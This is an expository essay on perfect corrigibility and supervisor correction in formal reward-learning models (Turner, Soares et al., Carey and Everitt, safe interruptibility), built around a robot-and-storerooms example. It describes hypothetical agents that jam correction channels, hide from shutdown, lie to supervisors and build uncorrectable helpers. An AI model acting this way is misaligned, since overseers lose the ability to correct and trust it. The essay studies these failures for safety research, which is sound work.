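# Perfect corrigibility as an assumption in formal models of reward-learning agents

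## Agents that learn their goal and the people who correct them

In AI safety research, corrigibility is the property of an agent that cooperates when people try to correct it. An agent is any system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot or a program. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists corrigibility among the field's recurring problems, because an agent may not cooperate when people try to fix a mistake they made in building it. Much of the theory concerns agents that learn what people want, and every mathematical model of such an agent needs some assumption about how well correction works. The strongest assumption, perfect corrigibility, is that a human supervisor can replace the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) with any other. Turner's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*,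 points out that designers can correct a faulty reward function after they see mistakes, but by then the agent may have changed its surroundings irreversibly.

### Decisions, value and regret

The models come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns to act from numerical rewards. They are built on the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function that assigns a number to each state or action, and a discount factor, explained below. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

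In one example, a robot is at a hub with doors to two storerooms, A and B. Its supervisor, the person or group who can correct it, wants one of the rooms stocked. The process has three states, the hub and the two rooms. At the hub the robot can wait or enter either room, and each move takes one step. It earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the room the supervisor wants stocked and 0 for every step elsewhere. The doors come in two versions: open doors, which let the robot return to the hub and try the other room, and locking doors, which keep it permanently in the first room it enters.

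A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. "Enter B from the hub, stay in B, leave A if the door allows it" is a policy for the robot. To compare policies one needs their value, which is the total reward that the agent can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward at the start, r₁ is the reward one step later, and E is the average over any randomness. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1, and an agent with γ = 0 considers only its immediate reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. With γ below 1, the sum stays finite even for a task that never ends, as long as the rewards are bounded. We can also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the process ends at the next step.

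Suppose γ = 0.9 and the supervisor wants room B. A robot that enters B at once earns nothing at the hub and then 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, for a total of 9. A robot that enters A and stays there earns 0.

A policy's regret is how much less value it collects than a reference policy, here the best one available. Staying in A therefore has a regret of 9. A policy can have regret even if the robot acted sensibly on what it knew, because the reference policy is one that somebody with full knowledge could have chosen. For example, a robot that waits one step at the hub to hear which room to stock, and then goes to the right one, collects 8.1, so its regret is 0.9.

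### Why the reward is only a proxy

Outside textbook problems, someone has to write the reward function. Turner notes that people may get it wrong because they run short of time, make errors, or do not know how desirable the various states are relative to each other. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a designer who wants traffic to flow and rewards high average speed. Vehicles that maximise average speed may block the on-ramps, which keeps traffic already on the highway moving quickly. Everitt and colleagues recount an experiment with a boat-racing game in which the agent went in circles and crashed into obstacles instead of winning the race.

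Such failures are a major reason to let the agent learn the reward function. Everitt and colleagues describe this as a way for designers to hand some of their work to machine learning. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from an expert's actions. Researchers used it to teach a program acrobatic helicopter flight from a human pilot's example, and the program ended up flying better than the pilot. In another method, people watch pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and choose the clip they prefer from each pair. This lets people without technical training teach behaviour that would be hard to program directly.

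To learn from people's comparisons, a program needs a model of how their choices depend on rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the usual model, in which a person prefers the first of two courses of action with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the total reward of the first minus that of the second. The person picks either one with probability one half when the totals are equal, and picks the first about 73% of the time when its total is higher by 1. The program then looks for the reward function that makes people's observed choices most likely.

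A learned reward is still a proxy for the true reward, which expresses what the supervisor wants. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) treat a network fitted to human choices as a proxy, just like a handwritten formula. Part of their argument is that a message of k bits can give the proxy at most k bits of information about the true reward, and human preferences are too complex to fit into any practical message. People also choose irrationally, and Everitt and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that one can infer nothing about an expert's reward function from the expert's actions without assuming something about the kind of irrationality involved. The training data also may not cover the situations that the agent meets later. Turner mentions an agent that exploited a learned reward predictor by volleying a Pong ball back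 and forth indefinitely.

A proxy can be wrong without doing harm, though. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judge a proxy by the behaviour it produces, checking whether the policy that is best under the proxy earns less true reward than the best policy could. If the supervisor wants the robot in room B and the proxy gives a reward of 5 per step there instead of 1, the robot still goes to B, but if the proxy rewards room A instead, the robot goes to A and earns no true reward. Harmful errors tend to be overestimates, since a maximising agent seeks out whatever the proxy overvalues. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as the existence of an action for which the proxy greatly exceeds the true reward.

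### Specify, act, correct

Marklund and colleagues observe that most known cases of reward hacking have been benign, and that people can typically fix them by changing the objective. The models in this field include this correction step. Turner describes specification as a game played in rounds. The designers supply a reward function, and the agent computes and follows a policy that maximises it. The designers can then correct the reward function, the agent maximises the corrected version, and the process repeats.

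A correction can be any intervention that changes what the agent does from then on, including a new reward function, a new policy or a shutdown. It reaches the agent through a correction channel, such as a button, a terminal or a training update. The designer who writes the first proxy and the supervisor who later corrects it may be different people, but this makes little difference to the theory.

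The cycle also describes ordinary engineering fairly well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that when a hand-written reward fails, people commonly train an agent, watch it, edit the reward and train again. They suspect that this process eventually works but is slow and requires expertise that many potential users lack. Their own method automates part of it. A person compares the behaviour produced by the current proxy reward with that of a safe reference policy, and a program uses the answers to learn a correction term, which it adds to the proxy before the next round. Sometimes changing the reward for just a few transitions is enough to restore the best behaviour.

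Turner judges the agent by whether it has low regret over the whole game, measured by the correct reward function, rather than by how it does in a single round. He gives the example of a robotic assistant in a factory. A mistake in its reward function may send it to the wrong place, which the designers can correct after losing some time. A similar mistake may lead it to break expensive equipment. Even if the designers correct the reward function as soon as they notice, the equipment stays broken, and in every later round the robot cannot do some of the things they wanted it to do.

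The hub gives a numerical example of the same difference. Suppose the proxy rewards room A but the supervisor wants the robot in room B. The robot enters A, and the supervisor immediately corrects it. If the doors stay open, the robot returns to the hub and reaches B on the third step. This path is worth 7.29 by the true reward, so its regret is 1.71, the reward the robot missed on steps one and two. If the doors lock, the supervisor corrects the robot just as promptly and the robot adopts the new policy just as completely, but it cannot leave A, so the regret is 9.

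Even if an agent stays able to pursue the right goal, people may not be able to give it that goal. Turner gives the example of a robot that hides in the factory to avoid being switched off. The robot keeps all its abilities, some of which it would arguably have lost by allowing the shutdown, but it becomes harder to correct.

### Two ways to take a correction

So far the robot has simply followed the latest reward function. How its designers represented the goal determines whether it has any reason to accept a correction, or to act so that it can receive one.

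A fixed-goal agent maximises its present reward function, and a correction replaces that goal from outside. In the example with open doors, the proxy reward is 9 for the uncorrected course and 0.9 for the corrected one, because the corrected robot spends only one step in room A before it has to leave. The proxy includes no reward for accepting the correction.

A goal-uncertain agent maximises a true reward that it does not know. It starts with probabilities over possible rewards and revises them as it observes people. Models of this kind are called assistance games, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists their principles: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially unsure what these are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. When people correct such an agent,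 it learns more about the goal it already had. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise distinguishes an agent with well-founded uncertainty, which learns its goal through the human, from an agent whose goal is settled, which can expect only interference from human intervention.

An agent that learns its reward from people may not belong in the goal-uncertain group. Murphy contrasts the assistance game with the more common procedure of learning a reward function from human feedback and then optimising it. Once the learning stops, an agent built the second way has a fixed goal, even though it learned that goal from data.

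Uncertainty by itself does not help either. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues point out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that an agent in an ordinary Markov decision process can ignore uncertainty about its reward, because it behaves the same way if it replaces the candidate reward functions with their average. But this holds only while the agent cannot learn more about the reward, and a human who can intervene gives it a way to learn.

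Suppose the robot at the hub gives probability 0.6 to the supervisor wanting room A and 0.4 to B. If it will never hear anything further, it may as well have a fixed goal that pays 0.6 per step in A and 0.4 in B. It enters A and stays, with an expected value of 5.4. Now suppose that after one step the supervisor will tell it which room she wants, wherever it happens to be:

| What the robot does first | Expected value, open doors | Expected value, locking doors |
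|---|---|---|
| Enters A at once | 8.32 | 5.4 |
| Waits at the hub | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The learning robot does best to start on the more likely room and switch if necessary when the doors stay open, but to wait when they lock. A fixed-goal robot with the same averaged rewards would walk into A in both cases, because learning what the supervisor wants would not change what it maximises. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study the general form of this situation, in which the supervisor reveals the true reward at a random time and the agent can learn nothing about it before then. They prove that the best behaviour until then trades off the average reward against the agent's ability to pursue a range of goals later.

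The goal-uncertain agent depends on strong assumptions, though it seems the more attractive design. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) expects an uncertain agent to defer if it also believes that people know the goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the agent must already be trying to maximise what a human wants, and that building such an agent is a difficult open problem. More fundamentally, a trained system might not match either kind of agent very well. Turner and colleagues warn in a footnote that thinking of reward as the agent's goal can be misleading, because in some common forms of training reward only reinforces whatever computation led to it.

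The question is definite, at least within the models. If the supervisor can correct the robot at every step and give it any policy she likes, how much loss can a wrong proxy still cause, and how much does the answer depend on the doors? How does the answer change if the correction comes ten steps late or sometimes fails to arrive, or if the robot's actions affect whether it arrives?

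## What perfect corrigibility means

In an appendix to his dissertation, Turner defines perfect corrigibility as a property of an agent and a supervisor as a pair (Definition F.245). The pair has it "when the supervisor can modify the agent's policy to any other policy", which is the strongest power of correction a supervisor could have.

With open doors, the robot has three choices at the hub (wait, enter A, enter B) and two in each room (stay, leave), which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 policies if we ignore those that choose at random. Perfect corrigibility requires that its supervisor be able to replace whichever policy it is following with any of the other eleven. An off switch is not enough because it gives her only one replacement, the policy of staying wherever the robot is.

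Doors that lock make the definition easier to satisfy. A robot in a locked room has no choices left, so it has only three policies, one for each action it can take at the hub. The supervisor can install any of them even after the robot has locked itself in room A, but none of them will get it out.

Turner calls the definition optimistic. He thinks it is obviously unrealistic to require that a supervisor be able to implement the best policy for every reward function. The agent may also act to avoid correction, or it may leave the range within which the supervisor can correct it. He sets these complications aside to see what follows without them.

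### What the theorems add

This sentence omits much of what one would expect of perfect correction, and Turner supplies it only when he uses the definition to bound regret. In his propositions, an agent follows some policy π for t steps and then switches to π*_R, an optimal policy for the true reward R. The table compares the definition with these propositions.

| Condition | In the definition? | In the propositions |
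|---|---|---|
| The supervisor can install any policy | Yes, explicitly | They need only an optimal policy for each possible R |
| The correction takes effect with certainty | Implied by "can" | The switch always happens |
| The agent cannot block the correction channel | Implied, but with no indication of when or for how long | The switch happens whatever π did first |
| The correction comes at a known or bounded time | No | It comes after t steps, or within t steps |
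| The supervisor knows the right policy | No | The new policy is optimal for R |
| The agent cannot influence what the supervisor sends | No | The new policy is optimal for R whatever π did first |

Blocking is the hardest of these cases to classify. If the robot has jammed its own radio, the supervisor can no longer modify its policy, so the pair no longer fits the definition. But Turner does not state when the supervisor must have this ability, so a pair could fit the definition at first and later fail it because of something the robot did. The question does not arise in the propositions, because there the policy changes at a scheduled time, whatever state the agent has reached.

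The definition covers the supervisor's power to correct the agent but not her knowledge. A supervisor with a flawless channel satisfies it even if she has no idea which room needs stocking. She would not meet the conditions of the propositions, in which the corrected agent follows an optimal policy for R. For that, someone has to know R, or at least recognise a policy that is optimal for it.

In one respect, the propositions require less than the definition grants. If rewards depend only on where the robot is, five of its twelve policies with open doors are enough to include an optimal one for every reward function. If the hub is the best place, the robot should wait there and leave either room. If a room is best, the robot should go there and stay; if it starts in the other room, it should either stay or leave, depending on how bad the hub is. The remaining seven policies include shuttling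 forever between the hub and room A, which can never beat staying at the better of the two. A supervisor with a somewhat limited channel could therefore still satisfy the theorems' requirements. *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* replaces the yes-or-no condition with a degree of corrigibility that depends on the starting state and the agent's own policy.

### Correctable and corrigible

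Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the notion of corrigibility in *Corrigibility* (2015), seven years before Turner's dissertation, but they used the word "correctable" for something close to what he defines. They called the AI systems of their day correctable because anyone who found a bug could stop the system and modify it arbitrarily. They reserved "corrigible" for an agent that cooperates with correction.

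A perfectly corrigible agent must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent should tend to repair it, or at least notify them. It must also preserve their ability to correct it as it modifies itself or creates new agents, so any agents it creates must be corrigible too.

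A robot can satisfy Turner's definition without being perfectly corrigible. Suppose the robot at the hub builds a helper with no radio receiver and sends it into room A. The supervisor can still give the first robot any policy she likes, so the pair still fits Turner's definition, but she cannot control the helper. By the standard of Soares and colleagues, the robot has failed because it has created an agent that nobody can correct. One could repair Turner's definition by treating the robot and everything it builds as a single agent, but then "the agent's policy" would cover machines that did not exist when the supervisor started.

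Soares and colleagues wrote a stricter list of requirements for the special case of a shutdown button. The agent's goal must make it shut down when someone presses the button, without giving it any incentive to prevent or cause a press. The goal must lead the agent to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise to pursue its normal task. They knew of no goal that met all these requirements.

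Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops one item from the list, the ban on causing shutdown requests, because he does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Soares and colleagues were concerned that an agent that finds shutdown attractive enough might do deliberate harm so that people press the button. Both points seem right to me as far as they go, since warning people is a very different way to get them to press the button than sabotage is.

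### Interruptions and learning

Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it gets no reward for that trip. This lowers the average reward for carrying to 0.5, which unintentionally gives the robot more reason to stay inside and sort.

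Their remedy begins with how they model an interruption. They treat it as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, so that it does not look like part of the task. At each step the agent chooses its action a, given its history h, according to

θI(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θI(h)) · π(a | h)

Here π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the policy it follows while interrupted, which might make it step back from a cliff, for example. The product θI(h) is the probability that the agent yields once someone has pressed the button. I(h) depends on the situation, and θ is a cap that rises towards 1 over time. The cap has to start below 1 because an agent that always stops in the same place might never explore what lies beyond that place.

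The policy π is safely interruptible if, for any rule about when to interrupt and any π_INT, some such schedule for θ lets the agent learn, in the long run, to act as would be optimal if it were never interrupted again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) says more simply that agents should learn how their environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions.

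Orseau and Armstrong give a small example of why this can fail. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, an agent can receive a reward of 0.9 per step by staying where it is, for a discounted total of 1.8, or 1 per step on a route that passes through a second state, for a total of 2. An interruption in the second state forces an action that gives a reward of 0. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the route's expected total is less than 1.75, so an agent that takes interruptions into account will stay where it is, while a safely interruptible agent learns to take the route anyway.

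Whether an agent is safely interruptible can depend on its learning rule. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the value of an action by assuming the agent will take the best available action next. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action the agent actually takes next, which may be one forced on it by an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in finite environments where every state can be reached from every other, provided the agent keeps exploring. Sarsa is not safely interruptible unless its update is changed to use the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

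They also assume that the designer has written a correct reward function, which Turner does not assume. A safely interruptible robot might have a proxy that rewards it for being in room A when its supervisor wants it in room B. She can remove it from A every afternoon, and it will neither resist nor learn to avoid her. But it will go back to A as soon as she lets go, because it has learned the wrong task and the interruptions don't distort what it learns. With perfect corrigibility, she would only need to replace the policy once. *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents interruptibility as an attempt to formalise one piece of corrigibility. It contrasts this with utility indifference, an earlier attempt to make agents indifferent to changes in their goals.

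### Obedience and shutdown instructability

Plain obedience means doing what one is told. Suppose the robot's policy is to go to whichever room the supervisor named last. It obeys every order it understands, but its policy never changes, and she has no order that would make it wait at the hub. A second robot ignores everything she says, but it fits Turner's definition because she can load a new policy through a port. The difference between the two shrinks as the first robot's vocabulary grows. If an agent would carry out any policy described to it, she can, for practical purposes, replace its policy.

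Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, make obedience precise for a single command, shutdown, and then add what it lacks. In their model the agent acts, a person decides whether to request shutdown, the agent responds, and the system either shuts down or carries on. The person's utility U measures how well things turn out for her, with 0 as a neutral level. A policy is shutdown instructable if it meets these conditions:

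- Obedience: if the person requests shutdown, the system shuts down with probability 1.
- Vigilance: the agent's behaviour ensures that she requests shutdown whenever, on the information she has, carrying on has a lower expected utility than stopping.
- Caution: the expected utility of shutting down is at least 0.

Carey and Everitt define obedience by what would happen if someone intervened to make a request, so it covers requests that the person never makes. An agent therefore cannot count as obedient just by arranging that nobody ever asks. Caution closes another loophole, in which an agent could make itself so indispensable that stopping it would be a disaster, and even a watchful person would have no reason to stop it.

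Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable policy has an expected utility of at least 0. Vigilance means that the person requests shutdown wherever carrying on would be worse than stopping, and obedience means that the agent then stops. Everywhere else, carrying on is at least as good as stopping, so the policy is no worse overall than always stopping. The caution condition ensures that always stopping has an expected utility of at least 0. They also show that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction, which means that the agent would still leave the person no worse off than shutdown if her values changed, as long as the change did not make her less vigilant.

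The guarantee depends as much on the person knowing when to use the off switch as on the agent responding perfectly to it. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that an agent can meet the shutdown criteria of Soares and colleagues in a one-round game and still leave people worse off on average, and that another agent can benefit them while violating those criteria.

Shutdown instructability and perfect corrigibility can lead to different outcomes at the hub. The robot is about to enter room A, the supervisor wants it to go to room B, and her only command is "stop". She gives the command, and the robot stays at the hub forever. The robot has obeyed, stopping has done no harm, and its value of 0 meets Carey and Everitt's guarantee. But its regret is 9, as large as if it had gone into room A and stayed there. With perfect corrigibility, she could have sent it to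 room B.

### Three awkward agents

A robot could crush goods in room A while reporting that it is stocking room B. Its supervisor is able to install any policy, but she believes the report and installs nothing. This case fits Turner's definition of perfect corrigibility, but the robot violates Soares and colleagues' rule against deception. It also fails to ensure vigilance, because Carey and Everitt calculate expected utility from the agent's actual policy, including its lies. A supervisor who believes the lies and lets the robot continue is therefore not vigilant. Turner's propositions do not apply to this robot, since the supervisor never switches it to an optimal policy.

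Suppose a robot would follow any instruction but is in a storeroom that no radio signal reaches. The robot and its supervisor fail Turner's definition, because the supervisor cannot change the robot's policy. The robot also fails Carey and Everitt's test of obedience, since they record whether the system shuts down separately from whether the agent chooses to comply. For Soares and colleagues, it would matter why the robot is out of reach. If it wandered off without regard for the signal, it did not preserve its programmers' ability to correct it. If a storm brought down the radio mast and the robot is doing its best to repair it, the robot may still be fully corrigible by their standard.

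The last robot breaks an expensive machine and then shuts down the moment the supervisor asks. If she could also have given it any other policy at that point, the pair has perfect corrigibility, because the definition sets no deadline and does not mention damage. The robot can also meet all four of Soares and colleagues' informal requirements. Carey and Everitt's condition of caution can rule this robot out, since the expected utility of shutting down includes harm the agent has already done. Turner deals with such damage outside the definition, by assuming in one of his propositions that the agent can still return to its starting state within a fixed number of steps.

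### A property of the pair

A pair can gain or lose perfect corrigibility while the agent stays the same. The same robot with the same policy can start to meet the definition when its supervisor gets a better radio, and stop meeting it when she is replaced by someone who has lost the password. Carey and Everitt similarly call their own concept a joint property of the agent and the human. *Defining corrigible and useful goals* instead treats corrigibility as a property of the agent alone, which is corrigible if it doesn't act to preserve its existing goals. By that standard, the robot in the storeroom could be corrigible even if nobody were able to correct it.

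The agent's motives play no part in Turner's definition. A goal-uncertain robot that welcomes new instructions fits it, and so does a fixed-goal robot that would weld its access panel shut if it had a torch. Soares and colleagues advise against building the second kind, a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". They compare this to adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil in a toaster that burns the bread. They worry that a sufficiently capable agent might find a way around limits that seemed solid to the people who set them. Some systems, especially those that have modified themselves or created subsystems, may be very difficult to correct without their cooperation, so the supervisor may be able to install a new policy only if the agent lets her.

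## Why analyses assume that correction always works

An agent can cause loss because it has the wrong goal or because it resists correction, and a model that includes both makes it hard to tell how much of the loss each one causes. The robot that a faulty proxy sent into room A had a regret of 1.71 with open doors and 9 with locking doors, even though its supervisor's correction succeeded in both cases. If the robot jams its radio on the way in, it stays in room A and its regret is 9 with either kind of door. Jamming therefore adds 7.29 to the regret with open doors and nothing with locking doors, since a locked-in robot could not have left anyway. Calculating these differences requires first knowing the regret when correction succeeds.

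Assuming perfect correction also sets an upper limit on what a supervisor can achieve. A supervisor who can install any policy at any time can do everything that a supervisor with less control can do, so if she cannot prevent a certain loss, nobody with less control can prevent it either.

The assumption also keeps the mathematics short. To model successful correction, one has to specify only when the correction happens and what the new policy is, whereas modeling resistance requires specifying what the agent knows about its supervisor, what it can do to the correction channel, and how the supervisor reacts. Turner and colleagues concede that it is simplistic to model the human as revealing everything in one message, but they think this captures many real situations in which the reward is unknown.

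### A goal that arrives later

In a delayed specification assistance game, the supervisor reveals the true reward at a random time step t. The agent's actions do not affect t, and from t onwards the agent follows an optimal policy for the true reward.

Many jobs have this structure. An Uber driver without a passenger does not know the next destination but can wait near many likely customers. Cooks in an empty restaurant can prepare for a range of likely orders.

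The only open question in the game is how the agent should behave before t. The answer depends on a quantity that Turner and his co-authors call POWER, which measures how well an agent in a given state could pursue a goal, averaged over the goals it might receive:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

V*_R(s) is the value of the best policy for reward function R starting from state s, and E is the average over the possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current step, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front converts the discounted total into an average per step, so POWER lies between 0 and 1 if all rewards do.

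Suppose again that the supervisor wants room A with probability 0.6 and room B with probability 0.4. With γ = 0.9, the states have these values:

| State | POWER, open doors | POWER, locking doors |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | 1 | 1 |
| Room A | 0.96 | 0.6 |
| Room B | 0.94 | 0.4 |

From the hub, the robot can reach whichever room turns out to be right. If the doors stay open, it loses little by being in the wrong room, because it needs only one extra step to get out. If the doors lock, its POWER in a room is the probability that the room is the right one.

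In their Theorem 2.7, Turner and colleagues prove that the agent's expected value V splits into two parts:

(1 − γ) · V = (1 − γ) · E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ · POWER(sₜ)]

R̄ is the average of the possible reward functions, and s₀ to sₜ are the states the agent visits up to the correction. The first part is the reward the agent can expect before anyone tells it the goal, and the second is how well placed it will be to pursue that goal when someone does.

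For example, suppose γ = 0.99, the doors lock, and the correction comes at step 10. A robot that waits at the hub earns nothing at first but has a POWER of 1 when the message arrives, so the formula gives 0.99¹¹, or about 0.895. A robot that enters room A gets 0.057 from the first part and 0.537 from the second, for a total of 0.594.

The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes perfect correction. Since the agent always switches to an optimal policy at time t, its value from then on is V*_R(sₜ), however it reached sₜ. If the correction message could fail to arrive, this term would need to be multiplied by the probability that it arrives, which might depend on the agent's behaviour. Turner and colleagues warn that maximising POWER may be a bad idea in some environments, because the agent may prevent people from correcting it or go where they cannot easily reach it.

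The theorem also implies that caution is pointless if every state has the same POWER, in which case the agent should maximise the average reward. Doing so is also optimal in the limit as the expected correction time goes to infinity. By contrast, when γ = 1, only POWER at the time of correction matters, because any finite period of lost reward becomes negligible.

### How long to wait

Decision problems with hidden information are hard in general. The best action can depend on everything the agent has seen so far, and computer scientists have shown that such problems are PSPACE-hard, which means that an efficient general method very probably does not exist. Turner and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the correction arrives with the same probability p at every step. In that case, by their Theorem 2.9, the agent can find its best behaviour before the correction by solving an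 ordinary Markov decision process with a new reward function and a new discount factor:

R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · E[V*_R(s)], with discount factor (1 − p)γ

With probability p, the message comes and the agent effectively collects a lump sum equal to everything it can earn from then on. Otherwise, it collects the average reward. The discount factor is lower than before because the waiting period may end at any step.

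At the hub with locking doors, the robot will spend every step until the correction either waiting or in the room it chose, so it only has to compare R′ for the hub with R′ for room A. With γ = 0.99, the right room is worth 99 from the hub and 100 from inside. The calculation is then:

- Hub: R′ = p × 99 = 99p
- Room A: R′ = (1 − p) × 0.6 + p × 60 = 0.6 + 59.4p

Waiting is better when 99p is greater than 0.6 + 59.4p, which means when p is above about 1.5%. The full values from the hub are as follows:

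| Chance of correction per step | Average delay | Value of waiting | Value of entering A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 steps | 32.8 | 59.4 |
| 1% | 100 steps | 49.3 | 59.4 |
| 1.5% | 67 steps | 59.2 | 59.4 |
| 2% | 50 steps | 65.8 | 59.4 |
| 5% | 20 steps | 82.4 | 59.4 |

The robot should therefore accept an average delay of up to 66 steps. With γ = 0.9, it gives early reward much more weight, so the threshold rises to about 17% and it should accept an average delay of only 6 steps. The threshold also rises with the robot's confidence. At γ = 0.99, it increases from 1.5% to 9.1% if the robot gives room A a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.6. With open doors there is no threshold, because entering room A at once is best for any p.

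Turner and colleagues give a reason for choosing a constant p. If designers know only the average time until correction, the distribution that assumes the least beyond that average has a constant chance of correction per step. That chance doesn't depend on how long the agent has already waited, so the best policy never changes during the wait. This is convenient, but it also means the robot keeps expecting correction no matter how long it has heard nothing. With p = 2%, the chance of hearing nothing for 500 steps is about 1 in 24,000. After that long a silence, a person would suspect a broken radio, but the robot keeps waiting at the hub and earns nothing.

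The same result can be written with a penalty term. The agent maximises the average reward minus a penalty for losing the ability to pursue possible goals, relative to a reference policy such as doing nothing. The weight on this penalty is p/(1 − p), the odds of receiving the correction at any given step. As p approaches 0, the weight goes to 0, and in the table the robot stops waiting once correction becomes unlikely enough. In his dissertation, Turner mistakenly says that the weight goes to infinity as p approaches 0, and takes this to suggest that an agent should be more conservative if it expects later correction.

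### What caution was worth in two small worlds

Turner and colleagues used their theory to evaluate an existing method, attainable utility preservation, which rewards an agent for its task and penalises it for changing its ability to pursue other goals. In their tests, these goals were 20 randomly generated reward functions. They compared an agent trained this way with one that maximised only the task reward, in two grid environments called Options and Damage. In Options, the agent has to reach a goal square and can irreversibly push a crate into a corner on the way. In Damage, a person paces back and forth and the agent can bump into them.

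Each agent acted for ten steps and was scored on a reward function it had never seen. The score was the reward from those steps plus the best value attainable from the agent's final state. Over 1,000 random reward functions, the cautious agent scored higher 78% of the time in Options, with an average lead of 15.59. In Damage, it scored higher only 49% of the time, with an average lead of 1.22 and a median of −0.03. The researchers do not know why the results differ between the two environments.

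They also tried a reward function that gives 1 for being at the goal and −2 for the side effect. The cautious agent led by 472 points in Options and 495 in Damage, which they call unsurprising because the method's designers built it to pass these tests. When they reversed the sign of the reward function, the agent trailed by only 2 and 20 points, having kept itself able to pursue either a goal or its opposite.

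The score in these experiments adds the optimal value from the tenth step, as if the agent had been successfully corrected. No agent was actually corrected, so one that would have resisted correction would have received the same score. The results therefore measure the value of caution assuming that correction works.

### Regular updates to an incomplete goal

In the delayed game, the supervisor sends a single complete correction at an unpredictable time. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a supervisor who can never state her whole goal but can, at regular intervals, revise what she has said.

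In the model, the state of the world consists of L attributes that the human cares about, and her utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can grow only at the expense of others. The robot's proxy for her utility includes fewer than L attributes, and the robot keeps increasing that proxy for as long as it can.

Suppose, for example, that a robot distributes goods between rooms A and B. Let x and y be the surplus in each room over what it needs, with a negative number for a shortage, and let x + y be at most 10. The supervisor's utility is

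U = −2^(−x) − 2^(−y)

so each further unit of surplus is worth half as much as the one before, and each further unit of shortage hurts twice as much. With a surplus of 5 in each room, U is about −0.06. If the proxy counts only room A, the robot keeps moving goods there from room B. When room B is 5 units short, U has fallen to −32, and when it is 10 units short, U is −1,024.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, this happens with every incomplete proxy, however the robot optimises. The main condition is that, for any utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set (here, one that is closed and bounded). Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. The example meets this condition, but it would not if the utility were x + y, because the robot could then move goods forever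 without making the supervisor worse off. The other condition is that some attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. If room B could never be more than 3 units short, U could not drop below about −8.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, and the system starts with high diversity and well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it started. The same happens for any other pair of attributes. If no attribute can go below zero, the best mix is 5 of each, for a total utility of 20, while the proxy is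 highest with about 7 of each attribute it includes and none of the others, for a total utility of about 14.

To fix this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the supervisor intervene after every interval of length δ. Each time, she looks at what has happened so far and then sends a new proxy, keeps the old one, or switches the robot off. Each correction gives the robot much less information than the one in the delayed game, since every new proxy is also incomplete, but she can keep making corrections and the robot always complies.

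Even this is not enough, because between two updates a robot could destroy an enormous amount of diversity for a little extra revenue. If the robot might do this, the most the supervisor can guarantee is a gain of zero, by switching it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, which means that it reduces an attribute missing from the proxy only as much as it must to improve the attributes the proxy includes.

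The supervisor must also choose the proxy well, by including the attributes that would give her the most utility per unit of resources. If the highest values are not all tied, any improvement in the proxy also improves her true utility, as long as the world stays close enough to its present state. She must update the proxy before the robot leaves this safe region, so the robot's speed multiplied by the time between updates must not exceed the region's radius. If the robot works twice as fast, she has half as long to respond.

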